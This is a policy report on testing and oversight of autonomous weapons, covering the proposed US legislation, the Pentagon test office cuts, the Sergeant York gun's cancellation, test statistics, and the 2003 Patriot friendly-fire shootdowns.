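| Waivers | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need | None for the review itself, but the under secretary can temporarily waive the updated legal review |
| Supervised defence against sudden or massed attacks | Exempt if it protects crewed bases, vehicles or ships | Exempt whatever it protects |

The expiry date is the bill's best feature. If the enemy changed its radar frequencies, the Army could rely on the hypothetical loitering munition's old approval for at most three years before having to show that the munition still worked. Weapons exempt under the old procedure would also need a review, unless they met one of the bill's own exceptions.

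The bill also keeps one official in charge from design to fielding, so the person who judged the early promises would later see the test results. But this official runs the department's research and engineering, and would often be judging technology that the same office had promoted. The Under Secretary for Policy would lose the current power to block a weapon on diplomatic or political grounds, even though that office is the right one to handle Gallego's concern about bases.

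Some of the bill's exceptions also free weapons from its testing rules, because those rules apply only to systems that its general policy covers. Under the directive, exempt weapons must still pass tests. If Congress passed the bill and the Pentagon then dropped the directive's testing rules, a supervised weapon that fires at incoming boats could face no testing requirement under either.

Coons and Reed also want operators to remain able to switch off a weapon that does not work as intended. The loitering munition would fail this requirement because it has no radio link after launch. The Army could add a link or use another exception in the bill. For that exception, the Secretary of Defense would have to find, after a full review, that the munition was safer and more reliable for its task than approved weapons under continuous supervision. The Secretary would then notify the defence committees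 and wait 30 days, and an objection from any committee would rule out the exception. This is a sensible way to handle weapons that nobody can recall, because their supporters would have to compare them with weapons a human can stop.

The bill's drafting needs work in places. It sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment" but defines those levels by how dangerous a failure would be, and then requires the same review for both. It also allows a temporary waiver of the updated legal review "for longer than one year", which is presumably a mistake for "no longer than one year".

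The Senate Armed Services Committee used much of the bill in its draft of the annual defence act, which it finished on 10 June. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the draft passed by 18 votes to 9. Liang writes that the text requires human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. The weapon must also keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also includes substantial parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, to write the directive into law. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the proposal was a response to public and allied concern about accountability.

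The committee also wants a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be more useful than another approval, because one unit may otherwise never hear that another unit's weapon nearly hit a friendly vehicle. With shared reports, officials could notice a pattern and withdraw the weapon before anyone dies. The text leaves the realism of tests to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

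The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 5 June, would leave the details to the Pentagon, instructing it to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. It goes further than the Senate committee's version in that it would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, called a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software that draws up target lists would then face some version of the limits on weapons, as CSIS has also urged. Liang wrote in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate committee's rules would pass the full Congress.

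### The duty to report waivers

Section 1061 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which is already law, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver of the directive. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but can include a classified annex.

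The duty also applies to any successor directive, so the Pentagon cannot end it by publishing the rewrite. The directive sets no time limit on waivers, but the requirement to estimate a duration partly makes up for this. If the Secretary told the committees to expect a six-month waiver, they could ask in the seventh month why it was still in force.

But the committees learn of a waiver only after the Secretary has issued it, and this section gives them no power to stop it. They are also not told when a programme claims an exemption. If the new directive removed a class of weapons from the review, those weapons would no longer need waivers, and the Secretary would have nothing to report about them. Congress would then need to know the number of exemptions to tell whether a year without notices meant that officials were reviewing every weapon or that hardly any weapon still required review.

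### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the update to the directive was pending, the Pentagon reorganised the offices that buy and use drones. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* at the start of July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. The Senate committee had already proposed a new command for robotic forces, led by a four-star general, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

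Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters and speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

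The command is not yet operating. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, leads the team that is planning it and reports directly to Hegseth. In a memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent, West and a deputy set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump their choice of commander. They want the command to begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

Neither the announcement nor the memo, as Vincent reports them, gives the command a role in approving autonomous weapons, though it might acquire one indirectly. West's team plans to consult Congress by the end of December on "acquisition and service-like authorities", which would presumably let the command buy weapons as well as prepare forces to use them. Under the 2023 directive, an organisation with those powers would submit its weapons to the senior officials for approval, much as the Army or Navy does now.

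Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo says that if legislation does not come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The senior approvals are required by departmental policy, not statute, so Hegseth could probably move them to the new command by changing the directive. That would be a mistake, because the command's mission is to field uncrewed weapons rapidly and at scale, and its commander would be deciding whether the command's own weapons were ready.

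## Independent operational testing: the Sergeant York gun and the 2025 staff cuts

In 1983, Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. The director works under the Secretary of Defense and outside the Army, Navy and Air Force. In 1985, the new office's findings helped end the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun with automated fire control that was already in production. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half.

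### A gun that aimed itself

The Army began work on the Sergeant York, also known as the M247 or DIVAD, in 1977. It wanted a gun that could travel with its tanks and shoot down low-flying jets and helicopters, and it planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes a vehicle with a crew of three and a radar and computer that aimed its twin 40-millimetre guns. Most of the main parts came from existing equipment, including an old tank chassis and the F-16 fighter's radar.

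A helicopter may be visible for only a few seconds, so the Army asked for a gun that could engage a target within about eight seconds of its appearing. In the fastest mode, Radar Auto, the computer ranked the targets, swung the turret towards the most threatening one in range and calculated how far ahead of it to aim. In the slower modes, the crew picked the target with a cursor on the radar screen or with a laser rangefinder. A crew member had to pull the trigger in every mode.

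Babbitt, Seven and Muckler (1989), in *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)*, analysed 271 engagements from trials held without live ammunition in 1985. They sorted most of them by who or what had chosen the target:

| How the engagement began | Engagements | Average time from target's appearance to trigger pull |
|---|---|---|
| Radar Auto | 3 | 6.7 seconds |
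| Computer chose or switched the target in another mode | 43 | 7.9 seconds |
| Crew used the laser or optical sight | 66 | 14.5 seconds |
| Crew used the radar cursor | 155 | 19.8 seconds |

Crews rarely used Radar Auto, and three engagements are too few to judge it. The 43 engagements in the second row are more worrying because the computer sometimes began an engagement that nobody had asked for, or moved to a new target while the gunner was holding the trigger. A gunner who was not very alert could then keep firing at something he had not chosen. In about one engagement in six, the computer had more authority than the crew had given it by selecting a mode. Testers who counted only hits and misses would not have noticed this, but the guns' data systems had recorded every step.

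### Production before proof

The Army hoped to field the gun in six and a half years by developing and producing it at the same time. It left the two competing contractors largely alone, reviewing their work for two days every three months. Michael Ditton, an Army lawyer, wrote in a journal of the Department of the Army (1988) that by most accounts General Dynamics' gun hit 19 targets in the 1980 contest and Ford Aerospace's hit nine. The Army chose Ford's gun. GAO thought both prototypes still needed so much work that the Army should perhaps have waited before choosing.

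Connor (1984), a senior GAO official, told a Senate committee that a check test begun in November 1981 showed Ford had not corrected the faults from the contest. The Pentagon approved production anyway in May 1982. Ford's contract gave the Army fixed prices if it placed its orders by set dates, regardless of how the gun performed, so waiting for better evidence could cost money. The Pentagon's inspector general later concluded that officials had presented developmental test data in a way that made it look like operational data.

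Congress was also poorly informed about the testing. For one durability test, the Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles, partly because subsystems kept failing. According to Connor, the summary for Congress noted only that there had been fewer test events than planned.

The first test of production guns under roughly operational conditions, in July 1984, lasted five days and involved three guns. The guns hit moving targets and could track several aircraft at once, but they had trouble keeping up with tanks, coping with jamming at longer distances and staying in working order. GAO called the results inconclusive. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put off orders beyond the 146 guns the Army had already ordered until it had run a longer operational test.

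### The 1985 tests and the cancellation

The Army ran two different tests in 1985. The first compared the gun with its contract specifications, and the gun met 141 of the 163 tested. Some of the 22 shortfalls were serious. The system that powered and moved the gun was supposed to run 260 hours between breakdowns but ran only 36. Still, a contractor could fairly have said the gun met most of its requirements.

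The second was the operational test, in which soldiers used the gun to protect a force in mock battles against aircraft. Fifty-one of these half-hour trials were valid. The Army would judge the gun effective if friendly losses to air attack were 27 to 36 percent lower than with the Vulcan, the older gun it was replacing.

Three groups of Army evaluators examined the results. The centre that had run the experiment worried that 51 trials were too few, so it gave more weight to the Sergeant York's more than 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft. It concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency then dropped trials in which the aircraft had posed no threat, which left an even smaller sample, and decided that the gun had met the standard. The Army Secretary's staff went further and called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan. The Pentagon told GAO that the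 three analyses were parts of one evaluation, and that the later work used more complete data.

The new test director's staff studied the same data and disagreed with the Army. They found that the gun was a small improvement on the Vulcan but did not adequately protect the force. Helicopters could hover and fire from beyond its range. The gun was also available for use no more than 64 percent of the time, against a requirement of 90 percent. GAO reports that the figure would have been about 33 percent if the testers had counted time spent waiting for parts and paperwork.

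Weinberger accepted the director's verdict and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. He called the gun's advantages "marginal improvements" that did not justify the extra cost, and expected to save $3 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). The gun's effective range was four kilometres, but Soviet helicopters could by then attack from six. The Pentagon had spent $1.8 billion and received about 65 guns.

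Time reported that Congress had also applied pressure, releasing money for the programme only on condition that Weinberger certify that the gun met its contract specifications. This condition was useful, but it tested compliance with the contract when it should have tested effectiveness in combat. Ford could have corrected all 22 failures and still delivered a gun that helicopters could outrange.

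### The stories about the gun

The Sergeant York is famous for stories that are harder to verify than the test results. In the best-known story, the gun swung towards a reviewing stand full of officers at a demonstration in February 1982. Ditton repeats it but credits it to one journalist, Gregg Easterbrook. Defense Media Network tells a version in which the audience included congressmen and several people suffered minor injuries, details that Ditton does not mention.

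In another story from Easterbrook, a gun locked on to a latrine fan. Ditton dates this to November 1982, after the first guns had left the production line, but GAO's chronology puts the first delivery in March 1984. The incident may have involved a prototype, or the date may be wrong.

According to an eyewitness Ditton cites, the most damaging story was false. After the Army released film of a test in 1985, reporters concluded that the Army had faked hits by blowing up target drones from the ground. The witness said that the gun had hit the drones and knocked them out of control, and that the range safety officer had then destroyed them.

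The anecdotes are not needed to explain the cancellation, but some of the jokes reflect a better-documented weakness. The radar found targets by their movement, so it struggled with aircraft that stayed still, and the Army itself concluded that the gun was ineffective against hovering helicopters.

### What the test director may block

The Sergeant York gun's early troubles were part of the reason Congress created the office in 1983, two years before the gun's failure in 1985. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, also cites deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. Lawmakers worried that the services were testing weapons badly and that Congress was not hearing about it. The director therefore reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary.

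The office's main power is over the tests. It approves the operational test plans for major programmes and any others on its oversight list, according to HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*. A major programme also cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, which makes small early batches, until the office has completed its evaluation.

The director cannot cancel a weapon or order a contractor to redesign it. The Secretary decides what to do about a bad evaluation, and Weinberger could have sided with the Army. The rule on production also does not prevent those small early batches, and GAO regarded this gap as a weakness as early as 1986.

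A weapon may enter service before its operational test. FlightGlobal reported that the office expects to test a new Navy anti-radar missile only after the missile reaches initial operational capability, which the Navy planned for early fiscal year 2027. Only one of three test firings in fiscal year 2025 succeeded.

### The 2025 cuts

Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office had employed 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts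 Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

The Pentagon has since reversed a small part of the cut. Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare team, which would handle a successor to the Sergeant York, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. POGO reports that one round of removals took 99 programmes off the list, including the Army's new rifle.

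Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in June 2025 that the decision would lead to deaths and waste money (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In October she and Representative Donald Norcross, a fellow Democrat, called the cuts "dangerous" and said there was no evidence the Pentagon had assessed their effects (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025)). Former senior defence officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought weapons might reach troops faster, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

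GAO's findings a year later mostly support the critics. The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff told auditors that they had to cover more programmes, often in unfamiliar fields, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Congress had also told the office to report on how the changes affected testing. As of May 2026, the office had missed the deadline, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

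The office can still publish bad news, as its findings on the anti-radar missile show. But the Sergeant York case depended on analysts who could reanalyze the Army's data and defend a different conclusion. With five posts for all land weapons, the office has little capacity for that work. The saving is also modest. The Pentagon spent six times as much on the Sergeant York alone, even before adjusting for inflation.

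The retesting rules of Directive 3000.09 still formally give the director an important role in autonomy. But many autonomous weapons are cheap and come through fast-track procurement, which the office's formal mandate doesn't cover. In February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route, the "middle tier" of acquisition, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Test officials told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid certain tests. Congress could extend the director's mandate to these programmes, but that would help only if the office also had enough staff to do the work.

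### What a clean test record proves

Even a well-staffed test office runs into a problem of arithmetic. Suppose a weapon has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers usually set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*:

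*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For fairly large *n*, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A weapon that fails almost one time in ten would still complete 30 firings without a failure in one test campaign out of 20. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,740 in total. If engineers correct the fault, the count should arguably restart from zero, because they have created a new version of the weapon.

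The observations also have to be independent. The Army's 1,200 engagement opportunities were weaker evidence than they seemed because opportunities within one trial shared the same few crews, ground and mock battle. Babbitt and colleagues count 29 valid trials, an average of roughly 41 opportunities each. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of opportunities per trial and *r* is the correlation between them. With an assumed correlation of only 0.1, the 1,200 opportunities would be equivalent to about 240 independent ones.

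### What breaks the calculation

Software updates are the most obvious difficulty. If a weapon gets new software every week, testers would have to run 428 flawless trials a day to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 before the next version arrived. Test flights of AI pilots raise the same problem when engineers change the software between flights. Testers can reuse old results if they can show that an update does not affect the function they tested, but this is hard to show for a neural network because retraining can change any part of its behaviour.

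The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. The Sergeant York's computer behaved erratically in a cold chamber below 25 degrees Fahrenheit (about −4 Celsius), which no number of firings in the Texas summer would have revealed. If a weapon passed 2,995 warm-weather trials but failed half the time in severe cold, and one use in 20 took place in such cold, its real failure rate would be at least 2.5 percent, 25 times the supposed upper limit.

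An enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Helicopter crews who knew the Sergeant York's range would have stayed outside it whenever they could. The average failure rate therefore means very little, because the enemy decides how often the worst case occurs. A red team, a group that plays the adversary, can find some of these weaknesses, but its tactics are not a random sample of what a real enemy will try, so it may miss weaknesses that the enemy would find.

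Evaluators can also spoil the calculation by deciding what counts after seeing the results. The Army's test agency may have had good reason to drop trials in which the aircraft posed no threat, but the exclusion would have been more convincing if the agency had set that rule beforehand. Testers also need to define failure broadly. If they had counted only missed shots as failures, they would have recorded a success each time the Sergeant York switched targets by itself and hit the new one.

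### How far simulation and staged fielding can help

Simulation makes large numbers of runs possible, but those runs only put an upper limit on the failure rate within the simulation. For a million runs without a failure, that limit is about three in a million. The real rate also depends on how often the simulation misses failures that would happen in reality, which only matching live tests can measure. If testers repeat 30 simulated runs on the range and all 30 agree, simulated and live results could still disagree up to 9.5 percent of the time.

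Under Pentagon rules, officials may not accredit a simulation as evidence for operational testing until they have verified and validated it, which includes estimating the uncertainty in its results, according to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026). The Navy gets some of the live data it needs for this by firing missiles at an old destroyer, which it steers by remote control to avoid risking a crew. It uses the results to check its models of how the ship's defences behave. The ship is wearing out, and the Navy has no clear plan to replace the testing it provides. Without new live data, the models would gradually become less reliable as missiles and defences change.

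Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. A simulated failure gives testers something specific to try on the range, and if it happens there too, they have found a real fault at little cost. This is a good reason to use simulation early, along with the digital twins (detailed computer models of a particular system) that GAO recommended in 2026, but not to skip range testing.

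Staged fielding can supply the large number of test cases that a range can't. Suppose an army deploys 20 automated guns at its bases. The crews choose every target, and each computer only records which target it would have chosen. If each gun tracks ten aircraft a day, the army collects 200 recorded choices daily and passes 2,995 in 15 days. A computer's wrong choice puts nobody at risk, and the army can compare the computers' choices with the crews', though the crews will sometimes be wrong too.

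The army could then use the upper bound to decide how much authority to give next. After 30 clean trials, a stage of 500 automatic engagements could produce up to about 47 failures, which would be unacceptable if a failure meant shooting at a friendly aircraft. After 2,995 clean and fairly independent trials, two such stages should produce at most about one failure between them. That may still be too many, in which case the army could make the stage smaller or allow automatic fire only against drones.

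But peacetime records come mostly from ordinary traffic over quiet bases, with no enemy trying to fool the guns. They provide little evidence of how the guns would handle jamming, decoys or a mass attack, so the army would still need hostile trials before it allowed automatic fire in war. It would also need to keep the records and let independent testers see them. The Pentagon's test office depends on a contractor for its store of test data, and GAO found that a halt in work on the support contract during the reorganisation disrupted access to that data for about two months.

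## Patriot in 2003: automatic fire and the attempt to take authority back

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 damaged a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. After the first shootdown, units restricted the system's ability to fire automatically. A battery destroyed the second jet while that restriction was in force.

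### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit at screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer compares its flight path with the profiles of known threats. The system also sends a coded signal to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically, a check called identification friend or foe (IFF). The screen then shows a symbol for the computer's classification, such as a tactical ballistic missile, which falls on its target from a great height, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal.

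Operators can select a symbol and call up more data, such as the object's speed. Whether a missile then leaves the launcher depends on two separate settings, the engagement mode and the state of the launchers:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

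In both modes, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that a high risk of error was acceptable for Safeguard because the alternative was a nuclear strike, while Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies where mistakes are much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode.

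That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast to manage by hand. The Army came to rely on automatic fire partly because of its apparent success in that war, which Hawley recalls made the Army complacent. The evidence for that success was poor. The Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, but later reduced its claim to 24 warheads destroyed. The leader of a congressional study put the number supported by the best evidence at between zero and four.

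### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby American Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

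The crew could check very little. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had working equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but had not loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

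Waiting might have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had also programmed the computer with very broad criteria, meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of concentrating on those Iraq might have.

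Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, doubted parts of this account. In The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), he said that the anti-radiation missile he knew to be in the area flew at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado was subsonic. The broad criteria may explain how the computer mistook the Tornado for the missile. Postol also inferred that the battery's data recorder had been off. If so, the crew's word would be the main evidence that the Tornado never answered.

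Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an early report, blamed the Tornado's route, saying the aircraft had reportedly missed a zone cleared for friendly traffic. The British inquiry later found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, and that planners had written those procedures without considering where Patriot batteries were positioned.

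The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied, but counted the rules among the causes. The British finding is more useful because another crew following the same rules could have made the same mistake.

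### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, told the Los Angeles Times the pilot probably knew a ground radar was tracking the aircraft but might not have known the radar was American.

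There is much less evidence about the battery, and no detailed public account of what its screen displayed, what the crew checked or how long they had. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) said that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody could have corrected the machine. But Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was there, recalled that people mistook the American missile's explosion for a mortar attack, according to The Register. StrategyPage's story may be a garbled version of that.

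Some pilots had already lost confidence in Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an F-16 pilot who said the batteries were regularly locking on to pilots. The pilot was relieved that nobody had been hurt and that one fewer radar could now target them.

### The standby order and the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, according to Hawley. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. This was a sensible emergency measure because it needed no new software and kept Patriot available against real missiles.

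The attempt to take authority back was flawed because it left the automatic mode on. In that mode, making a launcher ready also removed the last barrier to firing, so soldiers could not prepare for a possible shot without also permitting one.

The restriction failed just after midnight on 2 April, as two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from the area around Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises the military's findings, and Hawley together give this sequence:

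1. One battery identified an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which marked the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops nearby.
3. The matching reports made all three crews more confident.
4. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
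5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
6. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found an F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says that the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. If Hawley is right, the director unknowingly gave the machine permission to fire.

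*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) uses unnamed sources to describe what the crew saw. The screen showed what looked convincingly like a ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the crew's own position, and several batteries were tracking it. The crew could have opened a tab showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but they had only seconds, and the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

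It is uncertain whether that check would have saved White. Riggs's sources said the computer had labelled the jet itself as a missile, in which case the jet's speed should have shown that it was not one. Hawley says the computer was following a false track caused by interference between radars, and that the interceptor then happened to find the jet.

Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests how such a track could arise. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a second radar's pulse bounces off the same aircraft and arrives late, the first radar may mistake it for its own echo and place the aircraft too far away:

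extra distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

In Postol's example, a delay of 0.1 milliseconds adds about 15 kilometres to the apparent range. Because the radar points upwards, the false target also appears higher than the aircraft. For some positions of the aircraft and radars, the false target's apparent height, speed and descent closely match those of a ballistic missile. The speed tab would then have appeared to confirm that the target was a missile.

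The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software and could easily make the same error. If Postol is right, having several radars close together even helped cause that error.

But according to Riggs, another battery about 100 miles further south held fire that night when the second F/A-18 appeared to be a ballistic missile. Its officers had more time because they were further from the front, and they waited to study the flight data despite orders to launch. The next day, Echo Battery, which had killed White, saw what appeared to be 15 missiles at once and lost contact with the command centre. Its crew held fire because they no longer trusted the system. These accounts are hard to verify because the battalion's data recorders were not working.

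### Taking back more authority

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred it from firing without the Air Force's specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can obtain permission. By luck, there were no more missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

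Joseph Cirincione, who had led the congressional study of Patriot, told the Los Angeles Times that the military should have stood the system down until it knew why Patriot was shooting at aircraft. A complete stand-down after the Tornado was shot down would have saved White but exposed troops to Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Commanders needed to end automatic fire while keeping Patriot available to defend against missiles.

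The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement but does not require the launchers to go to standby, so the crew can prepare to fire without giving the computer permission to do so. If Weapon Safe had existed in 2003, the order to get ready would probably not have launched anything by itself, although the crew might still have approved the shot.

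The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and based on hindsight. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. Central Command eventually decided against any discipline.

### What the military already knew

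The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) "performed very poorly" in Iraq and that the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises before the war. Its members remained puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

*Machine Failing* (2024), citing Paul Scharre, reports a more specific warning from operational testing, where testers had seen the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operators' training. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made that mistake.

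Units in the field had seen false tracks too. Riggs was at an American camp in Kuwait before the invasion when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also reported false missiles, but according to an internal Army briefing, nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. The batteries still began the war with permission to launch without higher approval.

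These reports should have led to a new gate before the invasion. Someone could have checked whether crews could tell false tracks from real ones and, if not, narrowed the system's authority before anyone died. Testers and soldiers had found the problem, but their findings didn't change the rules of engagement or what pilots knew about the danger.

The board also explained why a small error rate was so dangerous in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computer mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. At one error in 1,000 sorties, more than four-fifths of alarms would be false. These error rates are invented, but they show that a system can classify almost every aircraft correctly and still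 be a poor guide to when to fire.

The board wanted repairs to IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence systems, and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. The British inquiry made 12 recommendations. The commander who reviewed them added that crews should check IFF in the air after every take-off, and that any IFF failure should trigger a cockpit warning.

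Better links have not ended such accidents. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet and targeted others. Investigators found that the ship's captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that the command centre team could not help him regain it.

*Machine Failing* places much of the blame for the Patriot incidents on how the Army bought the software. Raytheon and the Army left most user testing until the design was nearly complete, when changes were expensive. The article treats false tracks as harder to predict than the IFF faults. That may be true of the original design, but crews in Kuwait and Jordan had already encountered false tracks by April 2003. The more immediate failure was that the Army let the system keep its authority after crews reported them.

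### Hawley on supervising a machine that is rarely wrong

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that such alertness was largely the wrong thing to expect of people.

He argues that a more reliable machine can make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain. People struggle to watch a screen closely for hours when almost nothing goes wrong, and each correct decision by the machine gives them another reason not to check the next one. Because the machine does the routine work, they also get less practice at it and lose track of what is happening around them. When an unusual case appears, they have to understand the situation, find the error and act within a minute or less.

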